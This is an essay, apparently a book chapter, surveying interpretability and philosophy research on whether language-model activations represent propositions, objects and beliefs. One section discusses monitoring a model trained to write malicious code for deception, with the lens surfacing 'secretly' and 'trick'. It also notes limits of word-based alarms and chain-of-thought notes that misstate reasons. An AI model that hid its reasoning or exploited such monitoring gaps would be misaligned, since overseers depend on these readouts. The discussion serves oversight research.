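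*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this network to argue that if representing the world means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents a language model from doing so. As Chalmers points out, though, correlations are easy to find. The intervention is stronger evidence because it shows that the network uses the information. It also gives an example of error, since afterward the network had the pattern for a white tile on e4, although the moves of the game had put a black one there.

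The claim *there is a black tile on e4* rules out a white tile or an empty square there, so the network seems to represent a full proposition. The representation may be more like a map than a sentence. Nothing in the experiment shows that the network could represent that there is a black tile somewhere in the top row without putting it on a particular square. The method also needs a separate probe for every proposition, and researchers can train the probes only if they already know which propositions are true, which is easy in a board game but much harder in an ordinary conversation.

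Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas had already tried something similar with text in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). Their passages begin by stating the amount and colour of the liquid in each of several beakers. To find out what the second beaker contained at the end of a passage, they took the activations at the words that first described that beaker and chose the sentence of the form "The second beaker has …" that best matched those activations. According to Chalmers, probes of this kind worked for certain parts of the network. They are evidence of simple propositions, although the researchers supplied the subject of each proposition by choosing which words to look at.

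*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) limits what we can conclude from such results. It uses texts in which objects go in and out of seven boxes. The researchers trained 100 probes, one for each possible object, on the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model. Most objects are not in most boxes, so a probe that always output "not there" would nearly always be right. The researchers therefore counted only the objects that the text mentions. They found that the activations at the last token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes.

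This is compatible with the beaker results, which came from words spread across the text. But it suggests that a model may not store everything that is true in a story in one place. The model may work out what is in the third box only when someone asks, as a person who has just read a recipe might have to think before telling you what is in the pan. A thought log that included only active states would leave that proposition out until someone asked.

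### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Boxes and beakers exist only in the text in front of the model. A model also has information from its training, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a method called *causal tracing* to find out which part of the language model GPT-J was responsible for this. Chalmers describes the procedure:

1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which it answers "Paris", and record its activations.
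2. Run it again, but corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answers "Paris".
3. Restore the original activations in one place at a time and see where this brings "Paris" back.

Restoring the last token in the last layer worked best, as expected, because the answer comes from there. The next most important activations were in a middle layer. The researchers then retrained this layer so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also gave related answers, including advice to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower.

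The travel advice is the most interesting result because it shows that the edit did more than replace one word after one phrase. Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would give the same advice. But later work found that the effect was fragile. The edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Models also seem to separately handle words for the same thing, such as "cheese" and the French "fromage".

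If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then Rome has a tower called the Eiffel Tower. A network that produces the first claim but not the second is a bit like a student who has memorized the English meanings of French words but can't translate from English to French. The network has learned something, but causal tracing shows only a one-way link from the tower to a city, which is less than a full proposition.

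### What puts Greg in Italy

Consider two short texts:

A. Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru.

B. Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy.

If two statements pair the same people with the same countries in different ways, a list of active concepts would be the same for both. To tell the statements apart, a network has to *bind* each person to the right country. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) explains how one language model, Tulu-2-13b, does this and how we can read the result.

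They build on an earlier finding that the activations for a name or a country are the sum of two parts. One part identifies the person or the country. The other works like a tag, and things that belong together have matching tags. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each tag has just two numbers. For text A, we might find:

| Word | What it identifies | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | Greg | (1, 0) |
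| Italy | Italy | (1, 0) |
| Laura | Laura | (0, 1) |
| Peru | Peru | (0, 1) |

To see how well two tags match, we multiply their first numbers, multiply their second numbers, and add the results. Greg and Italy score 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, while Greg and Peru score 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so Greg goes with Italy. In text B, Peru would have the tag (1, 0) and Italy the tag (0, 1), so Greg would go with Peru, even though the four words still identify the same people and countries.

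The *propositional probes* of Feng and colleagues follow these steps with real activations. One probe finds the names in the text and another finds the countries. For each country, the method picks the name whose tag matches best and writes down the result as, for example,

LivesIn(Greg, Italy)

In a real model, a name's tag and its country's tag don't have to be the same, so the researchers had to find out which tags go together. They first erased the difference between the two pairs of tags, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they calculated which small changes to the representations of a name and a country would restore the right answer. The tags occupied about 50 dimensions of a 5,120-dimensional space.

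If these dimensions bind names to countries, swapping them between two names should also swap the countries. The researchers tried this on texts about three people, and the countries did swap. For our text A, the model would then answer that Greg lives in Peru. Swapping randomly chosen dimensions did not have this effect. The tags also match names to countries correctly in "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", so they do more than mark which words are in the same sentence.

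To test the probes, the researchers used texts that give the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. A probe's answer counted as an exact match only if it got all six facts right and added nothing. We can compare its scores with those of the model itself when the researchers simply asked it questions:

| Text | Propositional probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 0.97 | 1.00 |
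| Short stories | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The low score for Spanish comes partly from the probe for foods, which found the right foods in only 58% of the texts. When the researchers replaced the tags with random dimensions, the score fell to zero even for simple sentences, so the results depend heavily on binding. The method is less reliable with three people because it doesn't clearly distinguish the second person's tag from the third's.

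The probes were more accurate than the model's answers when something interfered with the answers. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" in front of the simple sentences, the model's score fell from 1.00 to 0.07, while the probes scored 0.98. The model still had the right pairs inside it when it gave the wrong answers. In another test, the text stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Here the tags themselves were sometimes wrong, and bound a job to the stereotypical gender rather than the one in the text. The tags can therefore misrepresent the text, and they pass all three of Harding's tests.

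The method finds only a bound pair in the network, such as Greg and Italy, and the researchers add "lives in" themselves. They can infer this relation from the fact that Italy is a country, because their texts connect people with countries only by saying where they live. But suppose a text says that Greg was born in Italy and lives in Peru. The network should bind both countries to Greg, so the method would report that he lives in both. If the text says that Greg has never lived in Italy, the method may well report that he does.

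To represent the full proposition that Greg lives in Italy, a network must also represent the relation "lives in" and distinguish affirming the proposition from denying it. A model that can correctly answer where Greg was born and where he lives must somehow distinguish the two relations, but the propositional probes do not show how.

### Position, name and pointer

A tag may just record a position, so that Greg and Italy match because both are in the first pair in the text. Earlier studies found evidence for this in short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested longer lists and found that position is only part of the explanation.

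In one of their examples, a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers run a model on the second text, copy its activations at the last token, and put them into its run on the first. What the model now answers depends on what the copied activations contain:

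| What the activations contain | New answer about the first text |
|---|---|
| The position of the right pair, which is second | jam |
| The name in the question, which is Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer, which is pie | pie |

If the copied activations contained none of these, the model would still answer "tea".

A language model needs something like this pointer because it reads from left to right. When it processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not reached "tea" yet, so it can't store information about tea with the name. To answer "Who loves tea?" later, it needs another way to connect tea to Tim.

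Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion weights. In a list of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle, where they relied more on the name and the pointer. A simple model that combined the three mechanisms predicted the language models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

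This makes binding look less like a trick that works only for short lists. Using the name "Ann" to find "ale" is closer to representing something about Ann than using the position "second in the list", which is a fact about the text. But each task uses the same relation for every group, such as loving in this example. The experiments therefore show how a network finds the right partner in a bound pair, but not how it represents the relation between them.

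### Who is deceiving whom

Matching tags would show only that two items belong together, which is not enough when either item could play either role. If a network represents that one party plans to deceive another, the tags would not show whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model.

One new method makes this problem easy to see because its results are lists of words. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described this method, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every token in a model's vocabulary, they calculate which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They average over a thousand prompts to find directions that have this effect in general. Applied to the activations at one point in a text, the lens gives a ranked list of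 words that the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was high on the list. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby". They also asked it to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. "Nine" appeared on the list first, and "seven" appeared in later layers.

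These word directions make up only a small part of the activations, but the model's reports depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues split the pattern for a concept into the part that the lens can read, about 6% to 7% of its variation, and the rest. Swapping the readable part of one concept for that of another put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%.

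The list usually gives us only concepts, though a single word sometimes comes close to a proposition. "Seven" expresses one as an answer to "What is 3² − 2?", because the question provides the rest. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept, the word for it appeared less often than when they told the model to think about the concept, but more often than when they didn't mention it. So if we find the word on the list, we can't tell which instruction the model received. The same difficulty arises with *kill humans* and *don't kill humans*. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens found "secretly" and "trick". These words are a good reason to investigate, but we can't tell from them who is tricking whom.

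Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the part of the activations that the lens can read distinguishes such roles. They used three smaller models and 2,400 sentences built around pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. The sentences vary who does something to whom, which person comes first, and the grammatical construction, so that a probe can't succeed just by looking at word order. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. At the end of the sentence, the results were:

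| What the probe reads | Accuracy in the three models |
|---|---|
| All the activations | 0.975 to 0.989 |
| What the lens leaves out | 0.949 to 0.984 |
| A random part of the same size | 0.589 to 0.643 |
| The part the lens can read | 0.573 to 0.587 |

So the models do represent something about who did what, but almost none of it is in the part the lens can read. This fits the philosopher Fintan Mallory's suggestion, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, that a network may contain several formats of representation at once, just as a language contains both words and sentences. The word directions may be one format, and whatever carries the roles may be another.

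We should treat the high accuracy for all the activations with some caution, because Dawlah and colleagues trained and tested the probes on sentences about the same pairs of people. When they trained a probe on some pairs and tested it on another, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283, worse than guessing. They think this results from how they set up the probe, but it still means they have not found a general pattern for "the one who does it" that we could look for in a sentence about unfamiliar people.

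In one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active word directions at the word for the person reduced accuracy about roles from 0.990 to 0.740, while accuracy on a question about the two people's professions stayed at 0.920. Removing random directions did little harm. In the other two models, removing the most active ones caused no damage specific to roles. So the words on the list may contribute to binding in some models, even though we can't read the roles from them.

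In another experiment, pushing the activations in a particular direction to change the roles affected binding no more than control pushes did. However, a separate check on the editing method failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak. The safest conclusion is that an alarm based on this list of words could detect that deception is among the active concepts but would probably miss who plans to deceive whom.

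### Turning activations into sentences

We would learn more about what a model is doing from a sentence than from a list of words. The easier of two ways to get such sentences is to read a chatbot's working notes, which already express propositions, so a thought log could in principle copy them. But Chalmers points to evidence from 2023 that such notes often give false reasons for a model's answers, and they are likely to leave out many of its attitudes.

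The other way is to translate the activations directly. Anthropic's researchers have used sparse autoencoders for years, but somebody still has to interpret what these tools find, according to Anthropic's post for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models to do this interpretation. The *verbalizer* turns a vector of activations into a description in ordinary English, and the *reconstructor* is trained to recover the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the recovered vector is close to the original, so the verbalizer has to write descriptions that contain useful information about the original.

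The researchers don't have to decide in advance which propositions to look for, which removes one of the main limits of probes. They report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and become more informative as training continues.

The descriptions contain full propositions, but this doesn't prove that the activations do. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could write "Greg lives in Italy" even if the activations contained only the concepts *Greg*, *Italy* and *living somewhere*, because that is the obvious sentence to make from them. The reconstructor would correct a wrong pairing only if the pairing made a noticeable difference to the vector. In the model that Feng and colleagues studied, the tags took up only a small fraction of the dimensions. A description could therefore match most of a vector and still put Greg in the wrong country.

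We could test this with our two texts about Greg and Laura. We would give the verbalizer activations from text A or text B, but not the text itself, and count how often it put Greg in the right country. We could then swap only the tags and see whether the description changed with them. Dawlah and colleagues suggest comparing these autoencoders with the lens on one of their own models, which would extend the test to roles. If the descriptions were right about half the time, the verbalizer would be doing no better than chance at matching people to countries, however fluent its sentences were.

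## What the internal states of a model are about

A language model's internal state with the content *the bridge is closed* could be about a bridge, as we would naturally assume. If the model was trained only on text, the state might instead be about the word "bridge" and the words that tend to go with it, since the model has only ever dealt with words. If a model also takes in pictures or operates tools, its states could also be about other things, such as the pixels in a photograph, a web page it has just opened or the cup in a robot's gripper.

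According to *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026), the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang hold that if a language model had beliefs to reason from, these would always be about statistical patterns of tokens. Such a model might start from the belief that "wet" often follows "it rained" and conclude that the ground is wet, which confuses words with what they stand for. Stoljar and Zhang allow that the conclusion might be about words too, in which case the model would be reasoning correctly.

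Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly say that models trained on text have no information about the things our words refer to. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a newspaper archive contains only text and we can still learn from it when a bridge was closed. It is harder to determine whether anything in the model has the function of tracking the bridge.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary without knowing any language. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never reaches the things the words stand for. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem* and applied it to programs that manipulate symbols. Language models compute with vectors instead, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that these models face the same difficulty.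 The problem is to explain how the vectors of a model that learns only from text could be about dogs or uranium, except in the sense that we interpret them that way.

Researchers use "grounding" for at least five different connections, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world |
| Sensorimotor | A word's representation and representations from the senses or movement |
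| Relational | A word's representation and those of other words |
| Communicative | Two speakers' ways of understanding a word |
| Epistemic | A word and the entries in a store of facts |

Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor grounding, which connects symbols to perception and action. But if we connect "dog" to a stored image of a dog, we still have to explain what makes the image an image of dogs. Relational, communicative and epistemic grounding also connect representations with other representations, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding solves the problem. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences we draw with them.

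The vector grounding problem is therefore mainly a problem about objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution combines the informational and teleological theories of content. They hold that a state is about something only if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.

A model's vectors easily meet the requirement about information. People write about bridges because of what has happened to bridges, and the vectors depend on what people write. This connection is indirect, but so are many of the connections between people and the things they think about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them about it.

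An internal state can carry information about something without representing it. Freire and colleagues cite Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that Llama-2 models have internal representations that reflect how things are arranged in space and time. Texts about neighbouring towns tend to mention the same rivers and roads, so a network that learned only which words occur together might end up with a similar arrangement. As Freire and colleagues say, a mapping between a model's states and part of the world does not show that the model represents that part.

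### What training selects for

A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and we can tell whether it succeeds by looking only at the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this its *proximate* function. They argue that training can also give a model's states an *ultimate* function that involves the world.

Their main argument is about the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. In a simplified version of this training, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one. Training then changes the weights to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. A state that carries information about whether the bridge is closed helps the model produce accurate answers, so training tends to preserve it. The state thereby acquires the function of carrying this information. If it later causes the model to output that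 the bridge is closed when it is open, the state has failed to perform its function. So a model that often produces false answers can still have states that are about the world.

One difficulty is that this training rewards whatever the judges approve of. If they all believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favour a state that matches their opinion rather than the facts. Perhaps the function of such states is to track what judges think. But teachers sometimes praise a child for repeating their mistakes, and we don't conclude that her belief about the Great Wall is about her teachers. The argument is also stronger when success doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, for example when developers reward a model for writing a program that runs.

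Grindrod objects that models are already impressive before this procedure, so it would be odd if such a minor step gave them intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is is irrelevant to whether its states are about anything, because simple animals have states about the world and a very impressive system might have none.

That is a fair reply, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's view has an odd consequence, much like Millikan's verdict on the network from a random number generator. If a network trained only to predict text happened to end up with the same weights as a finished chatbot, they say its states would not be about anything that the chatbot's states came to be about only through later training. The two networks would give the same answers about the bridge, but perhaps only the chatbot would have a state about it.

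### Is it only about the next word?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in some areas. The same situation can be described in many ways. A text about a closed bridge, for example, might read "The bridge is closed", "They've shut the bridge" or "You'll have to take the ferry". A network could memorize what tends to follow each sentence, but it would be more efficient to have one state for a closed bridge and predict from that, so training would favour a state that tracks the situation.

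The function of a network's internal state may concern more than words, even if training rewarded the network only for getting the next word right. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call one version of the opposing argument the *redescription fallacy*, which is to infer that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. This inference ignores the later training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that someone could go further and call a model just a number cruncher, not even a token predictor. If that description leaves something out, "token predictor" may too.

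Natural selection favours whatever leads to more offspring, but a frog's visual state is not about its offspring. The state helps the frog reproduce by helping it catch flies, so flies are part of the explanation of how it helps. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* compares language models to evolved creatures in this way, with reducing errors in training taking the place of reproduction.

The parallel breaks down because the frog gets a meal only if there really is a fly, whereas a network can predict the next word correctly whether or not the bridge is closed, as long as the text says it is. If every newspaper wrongly reported that the bridge was closed, a state that matched the reports would reduce the network's errors, and a state that matched the bridge would increase them. So training on text alone seems to favour states that track what the text says about the bridge, rather than the bridge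 itself. Such states track more than strings of letters, because very different strings can say the same thing, and we can't describe what they track without mentioning the bridge.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example, the network that learned to play Othello, can't show whether a state tracks the text or something beyond it. A list of legal moves determines where every tile is, so the list can't be wrong about the board in the way a newspaper report can be wrong about a bridge. Many of the games in the training data were also generated by a computer, with no physical board.

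The network can represent one object with two different contents. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that it represents tiles as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. It therefore represents the same black tile on e4 as "mine" when black is about to move and as "yours" when white is.

### Cameras, robots and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think giving a model a camera would settle what its internal states are about. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, receives signals that come from dogs by way of photographs. But its training rewards it only for making the right match, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking dogs and not just patterns in pictures and captions.

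Connecting a language model to a robot may not change what its states are about either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and a separate controller moves the robot. Nobody retrains the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so its states don't come to be about anything new. RT-2 is different because it was trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. If one of its states persists because it helps the robot pick up cups, then the cup helps explain the state's success, just as the fly does in the frog's case.

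In a blog post looking back on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robot models fit this pattern better than the ones they originally discussed. They also ask which part of the system has the content when a language model works with a memory, a search tool and other programs. Suppose such a system looks up the bridge on the highway authority's website and stores the result in a file. The file is about the bridge, but the model's weights may contain nothing about it.

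The site also connects the system to the bridge in a way that its training did not. If the bridge reopens and the authority updates the page, the system will get a different result the next time it checks the page. Its state then depends on the current condition of that particular bridge, even if the training data never mentioned the bridge.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that a model's contents might not match human concepts at all, because its training is so different from our lives. A state might then be about some feature of the world that was useful for prediction but that we have no word for.

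### Two networks and two liquids

If a network's states can be about the things people write about, two identical networks can have states about different things. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), Chalmers imagines thinkers without senses who can exchange words with other people. Two of them might be physically identical, one on Earth and the other on Twin Earth. Chalmers says the first uses "water" to refer to H₂O and the second uses it to refer to XYZ, because the people around them connect each to a different liquid. He sees no obvious reason why the same could not be true of language models, if they can refer at all.

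As we saw, matching texts on the two planets could produce networks with the same weights. Given the same question, the two networks would then have the same activations, so we couldn't use a probe or autoencoder to find out which liquid a state is about. Cappelen and Dever make the same point in *Making AI Intelligible* when they say that how a network calculates with a symbol does not determine what the symbol refers to.

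Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, rejects Mandelkern and Linzen's claim that a word's history may be enough to connect a model with the world. He argues that a word's history does not generally ground what the word refers to, drawing on work about explaining why one thing is so *rather than* another. We can see a difficulty of this kind with "water". Its history may explain why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since there is no XYZ on Earth. But that history also includes rivers and taps, so we still need to explain why the word refers to the liquid rather than to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirement about selection might help with a network's states, because we can ask which of these things it was useful for a state to track.

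A network's history can also connect it to two different things. Suppose someone copies the Twin Earth network onto a computer on Earth, and a plumber asks it whether the water in his tank is safe to drink. What it learned in training came from people who lived with XYZ, but its only connection with the tank is through the plumber, who is talking about H₂O. It seems best to say that its stored information is about XYZ, that its new state is about the H₂O in the tank, and that the network has mixed up two liquids, much as Al mixed up two men.

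This problem can also arise in ordinary use of a model. Suppose a company in Leeds and a company in Lyon run copies of the same model, with the same instructions and the same file names. Both copies have the goal *I delete the old backup*, and their activations are identical. But the goals are about different files, one in Leeds and the other in Lyon.

Chalmers suggests three ways for his thought log to cope with externalism:

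| What the log uses | Entry for the copy in Leeds | Does it tell us what the goal is about? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the environment as well as the network | Delete the backup on the Leeds server | Yes |
| *Narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the system | Whatever the two copies have in common | No |
| Environmental facts where available, and descriptions elsewhere | Delete the old backup in this folder | Only if we know which folder "this" is |

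We can answer the 'of' question by adding facts about the environment, but Chalmers notes that it is hard to say in advance which facts we will need, and we may not know some of them. Narrow content may be enough to predict what either copy will do next, and he thinks it will serve many of the purposes of interpreting a system. But the company in Leeds could not use it to find out whether its own file was at risk.

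Descriptions are a reasonable compromise. Chalmers suggests that we could usually replace "water" with something like "the clear liquid around here" and lose little. Such a description, like Searle's "the liquid that is causing this experience", gives us a way to find the object. But the logs for Leeds and Lyon would contain the same words, so we would still need to know where each copy was running.

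### Recognizing a name

So far, something has connected the bridge, the tank and the backup with the model. We can also ask whether a model treats a particular person or thing as one thing. Philosophers sometimes compare having a singular thought about someone to opening a *file* in which the thinker collects information about that person. In these terms, Ralph has two files on Ortcutt and doesn't know they are about the same man.

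A model that receives only text can't pick someone out by looking at them. Chalmers notes that a thinker without senses could still use "that" to refer to words it has received, and could perhaps borrow another speaker's "that". If a user writes "That dog is barking again", the model might have a state about the dog through the user, who can hear it. But more often the model has only a name.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to find directions in a language model's activations that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a named entity, such as an athlete or a movie. Pushing the activations along these directions could make the model refuse questions it could otherwise answer, or invent details about unfamiliar entities it would otherwise have refused to discuss. The directions seem to work partly by disrupting the components that normally carry facts about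 a name to the end of the text, where the model produces its answer.

The researchers had trained the autoencoders on the model before it became a chatbot, but the directions also affected the chatbot's refusals. The researchers suggest that the later training gave an existing mechanism a new use. If they are right, this is an example of the kind of change that Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument relies on.

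*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks this model about a person, features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for a familiar name switch them off. The model correctly answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Asked about "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers made up, it replies that it doesn't know which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

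The same feature can respond to many familiar names, so it isn't a file about any one person. Its content is closer to *this is one I know about*, which is partly about the model itself. The model can also recognize a name without having the right information. When the researchers asked it for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it recognized his name but gave the title of a famous paper that other people had written.

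### Facts that work in one direction

If a model had a file on each person, we would expect it to use a fact about that person in more than one way. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found a failure to do this, which they called the *reversal curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could then complete sentences that began with the name, but couldn't answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" The correct name was no more probable as an answer than a random one.

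The researchers also tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. It answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79% of the time, but reverse questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. This result is weaker evidence on its own, because people write much more about Tom Cruise than about his mother. The invented facts are better evidence because the researchers controlled what the models had read about them.

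The failure occurs with facts a model learned in training. If the prompt contains the sentence about Hawthorne, models can usually answer the question in either direction. The one-way edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome fits this pattern, because it changed the weights, as training does.

Later work suggests that the order of words in training is largely responsible. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on both ordinary text and text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. These models did much better on reversed questions. So a network of this kind can store a fact in a way that lets it answer questions in both directions, but ordinary training doesn't reliably make it do so.

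Even so, a model may have a single file on Hawthorne, rather than separate associations, but be able to reach it only from the name. Similarly, a library with a card index by author and none by title may have everything Hawthorne wrote, but we couldn't use the index to find out who wrote *Abyssal Melodies*. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to both text and pictures, is some evidence that information about one thing can come together in one place.

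A better test would use two names, as Frege did. Researchers could teach a model some facts about an invented composer under his real name and others under a pen name, then teach it that both names belong to the same man. If the model had one file on him, or could merge two, it should combine the facts without further training. Researchers could run the test twice, once giving the information in a prompt and once training it into the weights. Given the results so far, the model would probably do better with the prompt, which would suggest that it can build a file while reading a text more easily than it can keep one in its weights.

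A model's information about someone can be about that person even if it is scattered. Ralph's two files are both about Ortcutt because he saw Ortcutt both times. Similarly, everything a model has learned about the cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova traces back to her, whether or not anything in the model connects it. The scattering affects how the model represents her, and so the content of its states, but those states may all have the same object.

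### States about invented people

Uriah Hawthorne presents the opposite problem. A model could have a well-organized file on him, with facts it could recall in both directions, and the file would still be about nobody, because his name traces back to researchers who made him up. The model's states could have content but no object, like Ponce de León's desire to find the Fountain of Youth. We could say instead that they are about a fictional character the researchers created, but then we would have to accept that there are such things as fictional characters.

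Suppose that, unknown to the researchers, a man in Leeds called Michael Batkin plays chess. If the model outputs "Michael Batkin plays chess", Kaplan's point about the sketch of Santa Claus suggests that this does not count as a true statement about him, because he played no part in the experiment. It would count if his neighbour had asked the model about him, because the neighbour would be using the name to refer to him.

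People call it a "hallucination" both when a model credits Karpathy with someone else's paper and when it says that Batkin, an invented man, plays chess. But the state behind the first answer is plausibly about Karpathy and misrepresents him, while the state behind the second may not be about anyone. We can correct the first answer by checking the facts about Karpathy, but we can't do the same for Batkin because he doesn't exist. The model's features for familiar names don't separate these cases either, because they track whether the model can recall facts about a name, and it can presumably recall plenty about Sherlock Holmes, who is fictional.

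## When a model can be said to believe that something is so

Suppose a delivery company uses a language model to plan its routes, and a probe shows that one of the model's internal states represents that the bridge is closed. The model may believe this, but the dispatcher may instead have written "Suppose the bridge is closed", pasted in a driver's email that makes the claim, or asked for a story about a town cut off by a flood. Or the model may be drafting a petition to get the bridge closed, in which case the content is part of a goal. In Searle's formula S(r), the content r could be the same in each case, and only the attitude S would differ. This difference matters because, as Chalmers points out, believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

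Many philosophers use action to explain what belief adds to content. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's view that someone who believes that P is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if P were true. For example, a driver who wants to cross the river will head for the ferry if she believes that the bridge is closed, but will stay on the road if she is only supposing that it is.

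Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files of memories, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's starting description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. In such an agent, the best candidate for a belief is a plain sentence in the memory file, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence beginning "You desire that". The surrounding program gives each kind of sentence its role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on most theories of belief, language agents have beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel's theory is an exception, because it counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of believing. On his view, an agent without consciousness would be a borderline believer at best.

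A plain chatbot has no file that sorts its beliefs from its goals, so we have to look at its activations or its behaviour.

### Four standards for an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look at activations, because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. If we offer someone a dollar if it rains or a dollar if the train is late, her choice shows which she thinks more likely. A model can't collect the dollar, and we have no reason to think it would care about one. But we can read and change every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a state that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and that the model uses in working out what to output. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

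- *Accuracy.* The state should usually be right about settled matters that the model had every chance to learn.
- *Coherence.* If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also work for sentences joined by "and" or "or", and give the same answer when we rephrase a sentence.
- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
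- *Use.* The state should guide what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement seems odd, because people have false beliefs, and a model trained only on false newspapers might reasonably believe them. They grant that we could require reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but reasonableness is harder to test, and they want beliefs to help explain why models succeed. They also require accuracy only on some subjects, just as someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. The standards are for judging when it is useful to call a state a belief, so a model with thoroughly mistaken beliefs could fail them.

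### Early probes for truth

The first probes for truth relied on one standard at a time. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes sorted true from false with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein had noticed in earlier work that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes were detecting a property that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

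Collin Burns and colleagues had instead used coherence, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't be confident both that it is and that it isn't. This method also proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased sentences using negations. They think this is because many properties other than truth are coherent. For example, we could sort sentences by whether they are true in an imaginary world where the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and we would never contradict ourselves.

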